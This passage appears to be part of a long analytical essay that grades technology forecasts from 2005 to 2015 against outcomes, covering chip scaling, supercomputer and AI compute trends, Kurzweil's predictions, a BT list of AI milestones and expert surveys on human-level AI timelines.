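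On average, 74% of respondents expected the seven disputable items and 79% expected the fourteen failures. That difference is too small to mean much with 21 items, but there is no sign that greater agreement made a forecast more reliable. The three items with the most support (connected clothes, free storage and a trillion sensors) all failed. The tax payments and the AI director had support of 73% and 45%, and both happened earlier than respondents expected on average. If Ohio counts, the first blockchain tax payment came after three years instead of eight, a lag ratio of about 0.4. If only Zug counts, the ratio is 0.75.

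### First instances and thresholds

Of the eight forecasts that something would happen for the first time, only the implantable phone and the printed liver clearly failed, and the other six are disputable. The thirteen adoption forecasts each set a threshold, and twelve clearly failed. Digital presence is the exception only because its definition is so loose.

Adoption forecasts seem much less reliable than first-instance forecasts, but part of the difference comes from the wording. A single odd case can satisfy a loosely worded "first", whereas a forecast that a tenth of people will wear connected clothes requires widespread use. If only the tax payments and the AI director count as successes, two of the eight first-instance forecasts came true and none of the thirteen adoption forecasts did. Two successes placed at random among the 21 forecasts would both be first instances 13% of the time,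 so the survey alone can't establish that the two kinds of forecast differ in reliability.

On average, 79% of respondents expected each threshold to be reached by 2025, against 74% for each first instance, so they did not treat thresholds as harder. Their answers about AI are particularly odd, because three-quarters expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits, which would involve thousands of companies and their regulators, but fewer than half expected even one company to put an AI on its board. They were more consistent about blockchains, as more of them expected a first tax payment through one than expected a tenth of global GDP to be stored on them.

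### The nearest and largest misses

Of the forecasts that clearly failed, the one for internet access came closest. The council put the share of people online at 43% in 2015, so reaching 90% required a gain of 47 percentage points. By 2025 the share had risen 31 points to 74%, a shortfall factor of 90/74, or 1.2. ITU's estimate for 2026 is 76%. If the share keeps rising by two points a year, it will reach 90% in 2033, 18 years after the survey. The respondents' average date was 2024, nine years after it. Most of the remaining growth has to come from poorer countries, because 93% of people in high-income countries are already online, compared with 32% in low-income ones.

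The blockchain forecast missed, but by less than its reputation might suggest. The council valued the bitcoin in existence in 2015 at about $20 billion, or 0.025% of global GDP, and the forecast required that share to reach 10%. At their peak in 2025, all cryptocurrencies together were worth more than $4 trillion, between 3% and 4% of global GDP. But this measure compares the market value of an asset with a year's production, and it can rise because speculators pay more for the same coins. It is therefore weak evidence of whether blockchains had replaced banks and public records, as the council hoped.

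Respondents expected free storage sooner than any other item, on average by 2018. Of the respondents, 91.0% expected it by 2025, fewer than 1% chose a later date, and 8.2% said never. At the end of 2026 its lag ratio is at least 11/3, or 3.7, the highest in the survey. The council had relied on the price of storage falling about tenfold every five years. Providers could still decide to charge for storage, and in 2021 Google ended its unlimited free storage for photographs.

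The forecast for smart glasses missed by a much wider margin. The council's example was Magic Leap, which had raised $540 million in 2014 to build a headset that would project images into the eye. Magic Leap released a headset in 2018 but sold few and turned to business customers. Others shared the council's enthusiasm. The Irish Times' *Ten predictions experts made about the world in 2025* (2024) lists as a failure a May 2015 prediction that stylish eyewear would replace the screens of phones, computers and televisions. Smart glasses have sold better since then, but their buyers number in the millions, far too few for them to make up 10% of all reading glasses.

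The forecast for consumer 3D printing also required implausibly fast growth. Worldwide printer shipments had risen by 68% in 2014, to almost 133,000, so rapid growth looked natural. But Sammartino's comparison with online shopping, already available in 2015, correctly suggested that the forecast would fail. Online shopping had only 7% of US retail sales after more than twenty years of the web. 3D printing would have had to reach 5% of consumer products in ten years, although it required new machines, materials and designs as well as new habits.

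The largest measurable miss was driverless cars, where the forecast called for nearly 30 million vehicles and the shortfall factor runs into the thousands.

Most of the questions were about the respondents' own industry. The respondents knew what the devices could do, and many worked for companies that hoped to sell them, but they had less reason to know how many people would want a connected shirt. The council also chose items it expected to have far-reaching effects, so the list contained few modest developments, which would have been easier to predict.

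Sammartino blamed the method, comparing the averaging of opinions to design by committee. But averaging can't explain these results, because most respondents made the same error, and averaging cancels out errors only when some people are too hopeful and others too cautious. His other criticism, that the respondents had thought too little about incentives, explains more. He expected appliances to generate little internet traffic, and predicted that a company would put an AI on its board mainly for publicity. Yet he thought the survey was too cautious about driverless cars, and suggested they might make up more than half of the cars on US roads by 2025.

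## Computing power: chips, cost and supercomputers

Forecasts from 2005 to 2015 were more often too optimistic about hardware than too cautious. They predicted lower prices for computation, faster processors and an earlier date for the first exascale supercomputer than proved correct, and most of the new kinds of computer on BT's list never became ordinary products. Forecasts of the number of transistors on a chip were close. Only the total amount of computing for AI grew faster than the hardware trends implied, mostly because companies spent much more on it.

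### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and cost

Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which he first put at one year and later at two. Allan (2010) quotes the industry's own definition, that market demand for functionality per chip (bits or transistors) doubles every 1.5 to 2 years. Both definitions are about how much fits on a chip and imply no particular speed or price.

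The gains in speed came from Dennard scaling, a pattern the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. When engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and lower its voltage V by the same factor s, its capacitance C, the charge it stores per volt, also falls by a factor of s. The energy used in each switch is proportional to C × V², so it falls by a factor of s³. The smaller transistor can switch s times as often, so its power falls by a factor of s². Since s² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip gets no hotter. One generation of shrinking, with s at about 1.4, gave twice as many transistors and a 40% higher clock speed for the same power.

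This stopped working in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows steeply as designers lower the voltage that turns it on. If V stays the same, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of s, and the higher clock speed cancels that saving. Doubling the number of transistors then doubles the heat. The chip designer Naffziger (2006) said that scaling "doesn't bail us out any more". Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calculated that the drop from 5 volts to 1 had by itself cut power 25-fold, but the industry expected to halve the voltage only once more in the next 15 years. Processor speeds had already stalled at about 4 GHz, or 4 billion cycles per second.

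Cost per computation depends on how many transistors a dollar buys, how fast they switch, how many do useful arithmetic at the same time, and how much profit the seller takes. It can keep falling when clock speeds stall, because a chip can do more calculations side by side. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005), a set of shared targets that chip makers and their suppliers wrote together, put the long-run fall in cost per function at 30% a year and warned that this pace was getting harder to sustain.

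### Clock speed and feature size

The industry's clock-speed targets were far too high. The 2001 edition of the roadmap set targets of 5.2 GHz for 2005 and 6.7 GHz for 2007 (Kahng, 2002). Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2005 ran at 3.8 GHz. The 2001 edition is too old for the sample, but the 2005 edition was no more cautious. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) quotes Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who helped oversee the roadmap, calling the new proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures of scaling.

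The 2005 edition of the roadmap forecast that clock speeds would rise by about 17% a year until 2022, at the same rate as the speed of individual transistors. At that rate, 3.8 GHz in 2005 would have become about 41 GHz in 2020. The fastest desktop processors of 2020 reached 5.3 GHz in short bursts, so the forecast was nearly 8 times too high. In 2007 the roadmap cut the growth rate to 8% and, for the first time, listed a chip's maximum power among the limits on clock speed. It later cut the rate to 4%. The actual rate from 2005 to 2020 was about 2%, so each revision was more accurate but still too high.

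*Clock speeds will only double, triple in next 10-14 years* (De Maesschalck, 2005) reported a speaker's warning at an industry conference in Antwerp that chips were reaching their scaling limits. Its forecast was deliberately cautious but still too high, since doubling by 2019 would have meant 7.6 GHz and the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 5 GHz.

The ITRS roadmap's numbers were targets, published partly to show suppliers which problems needed solving. ITRS marked targets with no known solution as "red bricks", and warned in 2005 that the plans for wiring inside chips would be almost entirely red by the end of the decade. Scoring the targets as predictions is therefore a little unfair, though others used them that way. Luu recalls that engineers expected the end of Dennard scaling so widely that undergraduates learned about it in class. The 2005 targets were inaccurate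 even though the problem was well known.

The record on feature size is mixed. According to Kahng's figures, the 2001 edition of the roadmap forecast a physical gate length, the distance current crosses inside a transistor, of 9 nanometres in 2016. Gates on the leading chips that year were about 20 nanometres long, and later editions had already moved the schedule back, first by three years and then by five. But the 2001 target for the spacing of lines on memory chips was slightly too cautious. It was 22 nanometres in 2016, when manufacturers were already below 20.

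The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends more on their spacing than on gate length, which helps to explain why forecasts of transistor counts did well. Neild and Pearson expected chips with a billion transistors in 2006–2010, and Intel sold one in 2006. They expected ten billion in 2011–2015, and Oracle's SPARC M7 processor had that many in 2015. Both forecasts were correct, with lag ratios of 0.3 and 1.25.

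### A human brain for $1,000

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil forecast that about $1,000 would buy hardware able to emulate the human brain's functions by around 2020. He thought the software would take another decade. To be conservative, he put the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second, higher than several estimates he had collected. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in a small patch of retinal tissue. The whole brain weighs 75,000 times as much as that patch, which gives about 10^14 for the brain. An estimate based on hearing also gave about 10^14, and one based on a simulation of the cerebellum gave 10^15. Kurzweil estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take much more computing power, 10^19 calculations per second.

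In August 2005 Kurzweil told Forbes that he got the 2020 date by plugging in "the semiconductor industry's projections", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). But the chart of computing trends in his book reached 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. He brought the date forward to 2020 by assuming that specialised chips could improve value for money a thousandfold, and that people could use idle computers over the internet.

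Testing the forecast requires choosing a numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits, while AI programs often manage with 16, 8 or even 4, and a chip can do many more low-precision calculations per second. The research group Epoch AI accounts for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, which gives bit-operations per second. Its estimates for Nvidia's AI chips imply that one 2025 dollar bought about 3.9 × 10^11 bit-operations per second with the A100, released in 2020, and 1.4 × 10^12 with the GB300. The GB300 can represent 2026 because Epoch AI found that Nvidia had booked no sales of the chip's successor by July.

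Dividing by the number of bits gives the approximate number of calculations. The last three columns show how many times faster $1,000 worth of each chip would have to be to match three of Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power.

| Chip | Bits | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Brain = 10^14 | Brain = 10^16 | Brain = 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 16 | 2.4 × 10^13 | 4 | 410 | 410,000 |
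| A100 (2020) | 8 | 4.9 × 10^13 | 2 | 200 | 200,000 |
| A100 (2020) | 4 | 9.8 × 10^13 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| GB300 (2026) | 16 | 8.9 × 10^13 | 1.1 | 110 | 110,000 |
| GB300 (2026) | 8 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 0.6 | 56 | 56,000 |
| GB300 (2026) | 4 | 3.6 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 28 | 28,000 |

Using Kurzweil's chosen brain estimate of 10^16, the forecast was too high by a factor of 100 to 400. It was on time only if we accept both the lowest brain estimate and 4-bit arithmetic. The choice of brain estimate can change the answer by a factor of 100,000, compared with 4 for the choice of arithmetic precision.

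The table favors Kurzweil's forecast by using peak speeds, leaving out the rest of the computer, and pricing a fraction of a chip that, according to Epoch AI, cost about $12,000. Other choices count against the forecast. Adjusting for inflation would lower the factors by 40%, because Kurzweil's $1,000 was worth about $1,650 in 2025 money, and the chip prices include Nvidia's high margins on AI chips. A consumer product gives a similar result. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card went on sale in 2020 for $699 and could do about 30 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought 4.3 × 10^13 calculations per second, about 1/230 of the forecast speed.

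Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10^16 8-bit calculations per second in about 2036, a lag ratio of 2.1. Growth was slower from 2010 to 2023, at 39% a year (doubling every 2.1 years), according to Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, which summarises an earlier Epoch AI study.

Extrapolating Kurzweil's own data would have given a much better forecast. He calculated that the cost of a transistor cycle, which combines a transistor's price and speed, was halving every 1.1 years. A $1,000 computer in 2005 performed about 10^9 calculations per second. Fifteen years of halving every 1.1 years multiplies that by about 13,000, giving 1.3 × 10^13 for 2020, slightly below what the A100 and the RTX 3080 delivered. The extrapolation is roughly right, though partly by luck, because it compares an ordinary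 processor in 2005 with graphics and AI chips in 2020, and graphics chips were already much faster at this kind of arithmetic in 2005. Reaching 10^16 by 2020 required cost-performance to almost triple every year.

Kurzweil reached his forecast by assuming that the trend would speed up and that specialised chips would add a further thousandfold gain. Luu argues that Kurzweil produced an accelerating curve by fitting silicon chips together with a much older, pre-silicon machine. Specialised chips such as the A100 did arrive, but they helped to continue the old trend and did not add a thousandfold gain to it.

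Kurzweil wrote in the book that if he had underestimated the computing power needed to match the brain by a factor of a thousand, the delay would be only about eight years. At the slower growth rate of 49% a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 17 years.

His forecast for memory was closer. He used the industry roadmap to predict that $1,000 would buy 10^13 bits of fast working memory (about 1,250 gigabytes) by around 2018. Memory cost roughly $8 a gigabyte in 2018, so $1,000 bought about 125 gigabytes, a tenth of what he predicted.

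### Exascale supercomputers

In 2005, Neild and Pearson forecast that an exascale supercomputer, one that can perform at least 10^18 operations per second, would arrive in 2011–2015. At the end of 2015, the fastest machine in the official ranking, which uses a 64-bit test, was China's Tianhe-2. It ran at 34 petaflops, short of exascale by a factor of about 30. In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine in the ranking to pass exascale speed. That was 17 years after the forecast, compared with 8 years to the middle of the predicted range, a lag ratio of 2.1.

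Specialists did better but were still too optimistic. Around 2010, many supercomputer researchers and planners at the US Department of Energy were aiming for an exascale machine (1,000 petaflops) by 2018. The first one to appear in the ranking did so in 2022, 12 years after 2010 instead of 8, which gives a lag ratio of 1.5. The fastest machine at the end of 2018, Oak Ridge's Summit, reached 144 petaflops, a shortfall factor of 7. Two Chinese machines probably reached exascale in 2021, but their owners did not submit them to the ranking. Counting them would shorten the delay from four years to three.

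Power was the main obstacle to exascale computing. An exascale machine as efficient as the fastest supercomputer of 2010 would have needed about 1.6 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Frontier used about 21 megawatts. Designers could not achieve this gain in efficiency by shrinking transistors alone once Dennard scaling had ended, so they moved most of the arithmetic to graphics chips, which run thousands of slower calculations at once.

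Whether forecasts of exascale computing for 2018 came true also depends on arithmetic precision. In 2018 Summit ran a genetics calculation at 1.88 × 10^18 operations per second by using lower-precision arithmetic for much of the work. Forecasters who hadn't specified 64-bit arithmetic could claim that as a success, although supercomputer specialists normally meant 64-bit.

Kurzweil correctly forecast in 2005 that supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in 2011, at a cost of more than a billion dollars. For his forecast of the same speed for $1,000 to come true, the price would have had to fall about a millionfold in nine years. Governments could reach the speed on schedule by paying for a bigger machine, which a $1,000 limit does not allow.

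### Memory, storage and new kinds of computer

BT's other entries on processing, memory and storage did worst where they predicted a new kind of machine.

| Entry | Dates | What happened | Lag ratio or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100GB memory sticks | 2008–2012 | On sale in 2009 | 0.8 |
| Memory sticks replace hard drives for everyday files | 2008–2012 | Built-in flash drives and online storage took over | At least 4.2 |
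| Analogue co-processors in PCs | 2011–2015 | Not a standard part of PCs | At least 2.6 |
| Bacterial supercomputer | 2013–2017 | None | At least 2.1 |
| DNA storage device | 2011–2015 | Researchers stored a book in DNA in 2012, but no ordinary product followed | Disputable |
| Optical neuro-computers | 2008–2012 | Laboratory versions before 2005, no mass-market product | No credit |
| Molecular-sized switches | 2008–2012 | Laboratory versions before 2005, no mass-market product | No credit |
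| DNA computer | 2011–2015 | First experiment in 1994 | No credit |
| Simple quantum computer, 4 qubits | 2008–2012 | Experiments had passed 4 qubits before 2005 | No credit |
| Supercomputer as fast as human brain | 2006–2010 | 2005 if the brain is 10^14, 2011 if it is 10^16, not yet if it is 10^19 | No agreed measure |

Four of the entries had already come true in laboratories when Neild and Pearson published them. The quantum entry is the clearest case, because Kurzweil wrote in the same year that the state of the art was about ten qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. The entries earn no credit whether they referred to laboratory demonstrations or practical products, because the demonstrations had already happened and practical optical, molecular and DNA computers still don't exist.

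Kurzweil was also too hopeful about molecular computing. He expected three-dimensional circuits that assemble themselves from molecules to replace the silicon chip, and wrote in 2005 that this had become the mainstream view. Manufacturers did build three-dimensional chips, but by stacking layers of silicon. Each rival to silicon had to overtake a technology that thousands of engineers were improving every year, whereas a forecast of higher-capacity memory sticks depended only on that improvement continuing.

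### How total AI computing outgrew the price trend

Total capacity is the best evidence for the view that people underestimated hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, more than twice the yearly growth factor for performance per dollar. The total passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The largest data centre alone has the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is about 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, or 3,000 times the exascale threshold, though the official supercomputer ranking counts 64-bit operations, which AI chips do far more slowly.

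Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the chips covered by Epoch AI's quarterly data in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 16 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. Multiplied together, these increases raised the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold. Spending accounted for three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

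The extra money helped because AI calculations divide easily among many chips. Buying twice as many chips can give nearly twice the computing power, even if no single processor gets faster. Kurzweil recognised in 2005 that Intel was turning to several processors per chip, and he correctly predicted that designers would go further in that direction to control heat. But using more chips takes more power. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year.

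According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But counting chips may understate the recent gains. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

Among the authors in the sample, Kurzweil came closest before 2015 to forecasting total computing capacity and spending on it. BT's list has no entry for either. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument for a singularity in 2045, Kurzweil expected yearly spending on computation to reach $1 trillion by 2030. At the price he forecast for the early 2030s, that would buy at least 10^26 calculations per second of new capacity each year. But he expected spending to rise only tenfold in 25 years, or about 10% a year, with falling prices accounting for almost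 all the growth in capacity. By contrast, spending on AI chips grew about 2.7-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

His total is not due yet, so it gets no score. The stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which means manufacturers added the equivalent of about 10 million H100s, or 2 × 10^22 8-bit calculations per second. If annual additions grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 10^26 in about 2035. The forecast of total capacity would then be only a few years late, compared with about 16 years for the $1,000 brain, because higher spending would have made up for most of the price decline that did not happen.

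## Artificial intelligence

Forecasters between 2005 and 2015 mostly expected AI's early successes too soon, but some later ones have come earlier than they expected. Neild and Pearson predicted a series of AI achievements over about twenty years, from convincing chatbots before 2010 to a Nobel Prize in the 2020s. Almost none of those due by 2020 had happened by then. Most of the progress on the list came between 2023 and 2026 from language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

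Some forecasts were on time. Neild and Pearson expected a portable device that could translate simple conversation to arrive between 2008 and 2012. Gershenfeld pointed out in 2011 that a phone app could already do it, so the lag ratio was at most 1.2.

### BT's ladder from chatbots to a Nobel Prize

Several BT entries describe an "AI Entity" that passes an exam or receives an award. This can mean either that an AI does work of the required standard or that an institution formally grants it the qualification or award. The scores here use the first meaning. Under the second, the exam and degree entries have all failed, because no exam board or university is known to have given an AI an ordinary qualification.

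The chatbot forecast for 2006–2010 was that 95% of people would be unable to tell a chatbot from a person. Nobody has measured that share directly, but researchers have run versions of the Turing test. In one version, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. If 5% of judges could always tell and the other 95% guessed, judges would pick the machine as the person 47.5% of the time, so the forecast requires a machine that is picked at least that often.

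In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran this version with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56% with the same instruction. Without it, the models scored 36% and 38%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. One would expect such scores if about a quarter of the judges could tell which was the person and the rest guessed. The researchers also repeated the test with 15-minute conversations.

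The forecast therefore came true in 2025, at least for short chats with a model playing a character. The lag ratio is 20/3, or 6.7, which is high partly because Neild and Pearson had allowed only three years. Experienced judges might still be better at identifying a model. Jones and Bergen found in an earlier test (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023) that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, were better at spotting them.

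The next entries are two British school exams, the GCSE, taken at about 16, and the A level, taken at about 18. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), from the AI company DeepMind, trained a model on maths problems and gave it 40 questions from exams for 16-year-olds. The model answered 14 correctly, equivalent to an E grade. Colleges and employers usually asked for a C, but an E was officially a pass, so the lag ratio for the GCSE could be as low as 2.8.

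GPT-3.5 is a more convincing candidate. *The impact of AI in physics education* (Yeadon and Hardy, 2024) reports its scores on 1,337 physics questions: 83.4% at GCSE level, 63.8% at A level and 37.4% on questions from introductory university textbooks. OpenAI released the tested version in 2023, which gives lag ratios of 3.6 for the GCSE and 2.3 for the A level. Japan's Todai Robot scored above the average applicant on a mock university entrance exam in 2015, but it relied on separate programs for different subjects, so it hardly fits the description of a single AI passing its exams.

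The usual pass mark for a degree at British universities is 40%, so GPT-3.5's physics score was just short of a pass. GPT-4, also from 2023, typically scored around 50% on physics exams at Durham University, according to a study that Yeadon and Hardy cite. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted ChatGPT's answers to psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. On average, the AI scored half a grade boundary higher than real students, and 94% of its submissions raised no concerns with markers, according to the BBC's *AI can beat university students, study suggests*. In another study, ChatGPT correctly answered 65% of more than 5,500 university exam and assignment questions in science and engineering when given the simplest instructions, according to ZME Science.

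These studies cover only written questions, but a degree usually also requires practical work or a dissertation. If answering written questions is enough, AI reached degree standard in 2023, which gives a lag ratio of 1.8.

The forecast "Most software written by machine", made for 2013–2017, was already true in one sense in 2005, because compilers turn programmers' code into the instructions that computers run. It deserves credit only if AI writes the code that people used to write. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI now writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that a person still has to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Leading AI laboratories are not representative of other companies, and nobody has measured how much of all software AI writes. The lag ratio is about 2.1 if the laboratories' own code is enough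 to fulfil the forecast, and at least 2.1 if it is not.

In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, settling a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). A PhD requires an original contribution to knowledge, and this result would make a strong thesis. But doctoral students also have to judge whether their own results are sound, and AI is less reliable at that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

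The best evidence that AI can do work at the level of a Nobel Prize comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. OpenAI also published a Lean version of that proof, as it explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

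AI had already helped win a Nobel Prize. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The science prizes go only to people, so a program could not receive one even if it did all the work.

| BT entry | Dates | When AI did the work | Lag ratio | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that 95% of people can't tell from a person | 2006–2010 | 2025, in short chats | 6.7 | None needed |
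| Passes GCSE | 2008–2012 | 2019 at grade E, or 2023 | 2.8 or 3.6 | Not awarded |
| Passes A level | 2011–2015 | 2023 | 2.3 | Not awarded |
| Gains degree | 2013–2017 | 2023, for written work | 1.8 | Not awarded |
| Most software written by machine | 2013–2017 | By 2026 at Google DeepMind; unmeasured worldwide | About 2.1, or at least 2.1 | None needed |
| Gains PhD | 2020s | 2026, disputable | Not due; 1.1 if 2026 counts | Not awarded |
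| Awarded Nobel Prize | 2020s | 2026 in mathematics, disputable | Not due; 1.1 if 2026 counts | Not awarded |

### What the experts expected

Researchers who surveyed AI experts in this period usually asked in what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The answers depended on how the researchers defined human-level AI and on who replied. The table gives the median years.

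| Survey | Replies | What the AI must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Pass a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | Replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Do most human professions as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| The most-cited AI authors among those 170 | 29 | The same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

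The largest of these surveys is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom. They invited 549 people from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad, humanlike abilities), members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Of those invited, 31% replied. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Müller and Bostrom left out people who answered "never", but this made little difference to the 50% date because only 4.1% gave that answer.

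The sample is weighted towards enthusiasts, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences. The response rate was 65% among the AGI group, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers. The AGI group also gave the earliest 50% date, 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 for the others.

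The median forecast dates for human-level AI were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but no AI could carry out most human professions that year. This is consistent with the forecast, which gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by then. A straight line between the two dates gives a chance of about 20% by the end of 2026, so its absence since 2022 is not surprising either. To check whether such probabilities were accurate, researchers would need many forecasts of events that don't all depend on the same breakthrough.

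AI still falls short of Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be able to do most professions, including physical ones, but it is getting closer in computer-based work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. An AI that could do only office work might meet just one of these definitions.

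Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, used a stricter definition that included scientific creativity, common sense and social skills, and got later dates. They also asked their respondents, who had thought hard about AI, whether IBM's Watson computer would beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance, and it won by a clear margin.

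Other experts were much more cautious. Müller and Bostrom also published the results of a 2006 poll at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the workshop there that founded the field. Of the 123 respondents, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence," and another 41% said they never would. The 5% who said it would take ten years or less were wrong.

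Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. Most said they had come less than a tenth of the way to human ability, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), and only one had seen progress speed up. At a steady pace, a tenth in twenty years would leave another 180 years to go, but language models soon brought sudden gains in many subfields at once.

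### Twenty years away

Many people suspect that AI forecasters always give a date about twenty years ahead, close enough to attract interest but too far off to embarrass them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using, for example, the midpoint of a range or the median estimate from a group of experts.

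Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) based their best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to show whether the person making it was an expert. As a result, several people, including Kurzweil, counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Grace (2016) found the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Sotala (2016) confirmed it in a post of the same name.

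Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' backgrounds and found differences between the groups. The share who expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people outside these three groups. About 23% of the other AI researchers put it more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of the AGI researchers.

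Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, most of them made before interest in AI slumped in the 1980s and 1990s. But the common forecast of "15 to 25 years" could still be right. Made in 2012, it pointed to 2027–2037, which looks much more plausible now than it did then.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", steady work whose duration people can estimate fairly well, from "insight", whose timing they can't. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought its age suggested that a solution was probably not close, but warned that any forecast would need a very wide margin of error. The proof came 14 years later, after mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years, which supports their warning.

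### Kurzweil's 2029

Among the 95 dates, Kurzweil's needed no interpretation, because he wrote that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". The forecast isn't due yet, but it looks better than most from the period. If the 2025 test counted, the forecast would have come true four years early, and the lag ratio from *The Singularity Is Near* would be 20/24, or about 0.8.

Passing a five- or fifteen-minute Turing test probably doesn't count as the pass Kurzweil predicted. The rules of his $20,000 bet require three judges to interview the machine for two hours each, and a persistent judge can learn far more in that time. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that when participants asked, the survey's organisers told them to think of a one-hour test, because a chatbot might trick its way through a five-minute one.

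In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argued that Kurzweil's inaccurate grading of his own record cast some doubt on his later predictions. That was reasonable, but his date for the Turing test has held up better than the argument behind it. He expected computing power to be far cheaper by 2020 than it was, and he expected programmers to learn from the brain how to write the software. Companies made up for the higher price by spending far more on hardware, and they built convincing chatbots without first working out how the brain functions. His date may therefore prove right because his two large errors cancelled out.

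### When early dates gave way to late ones

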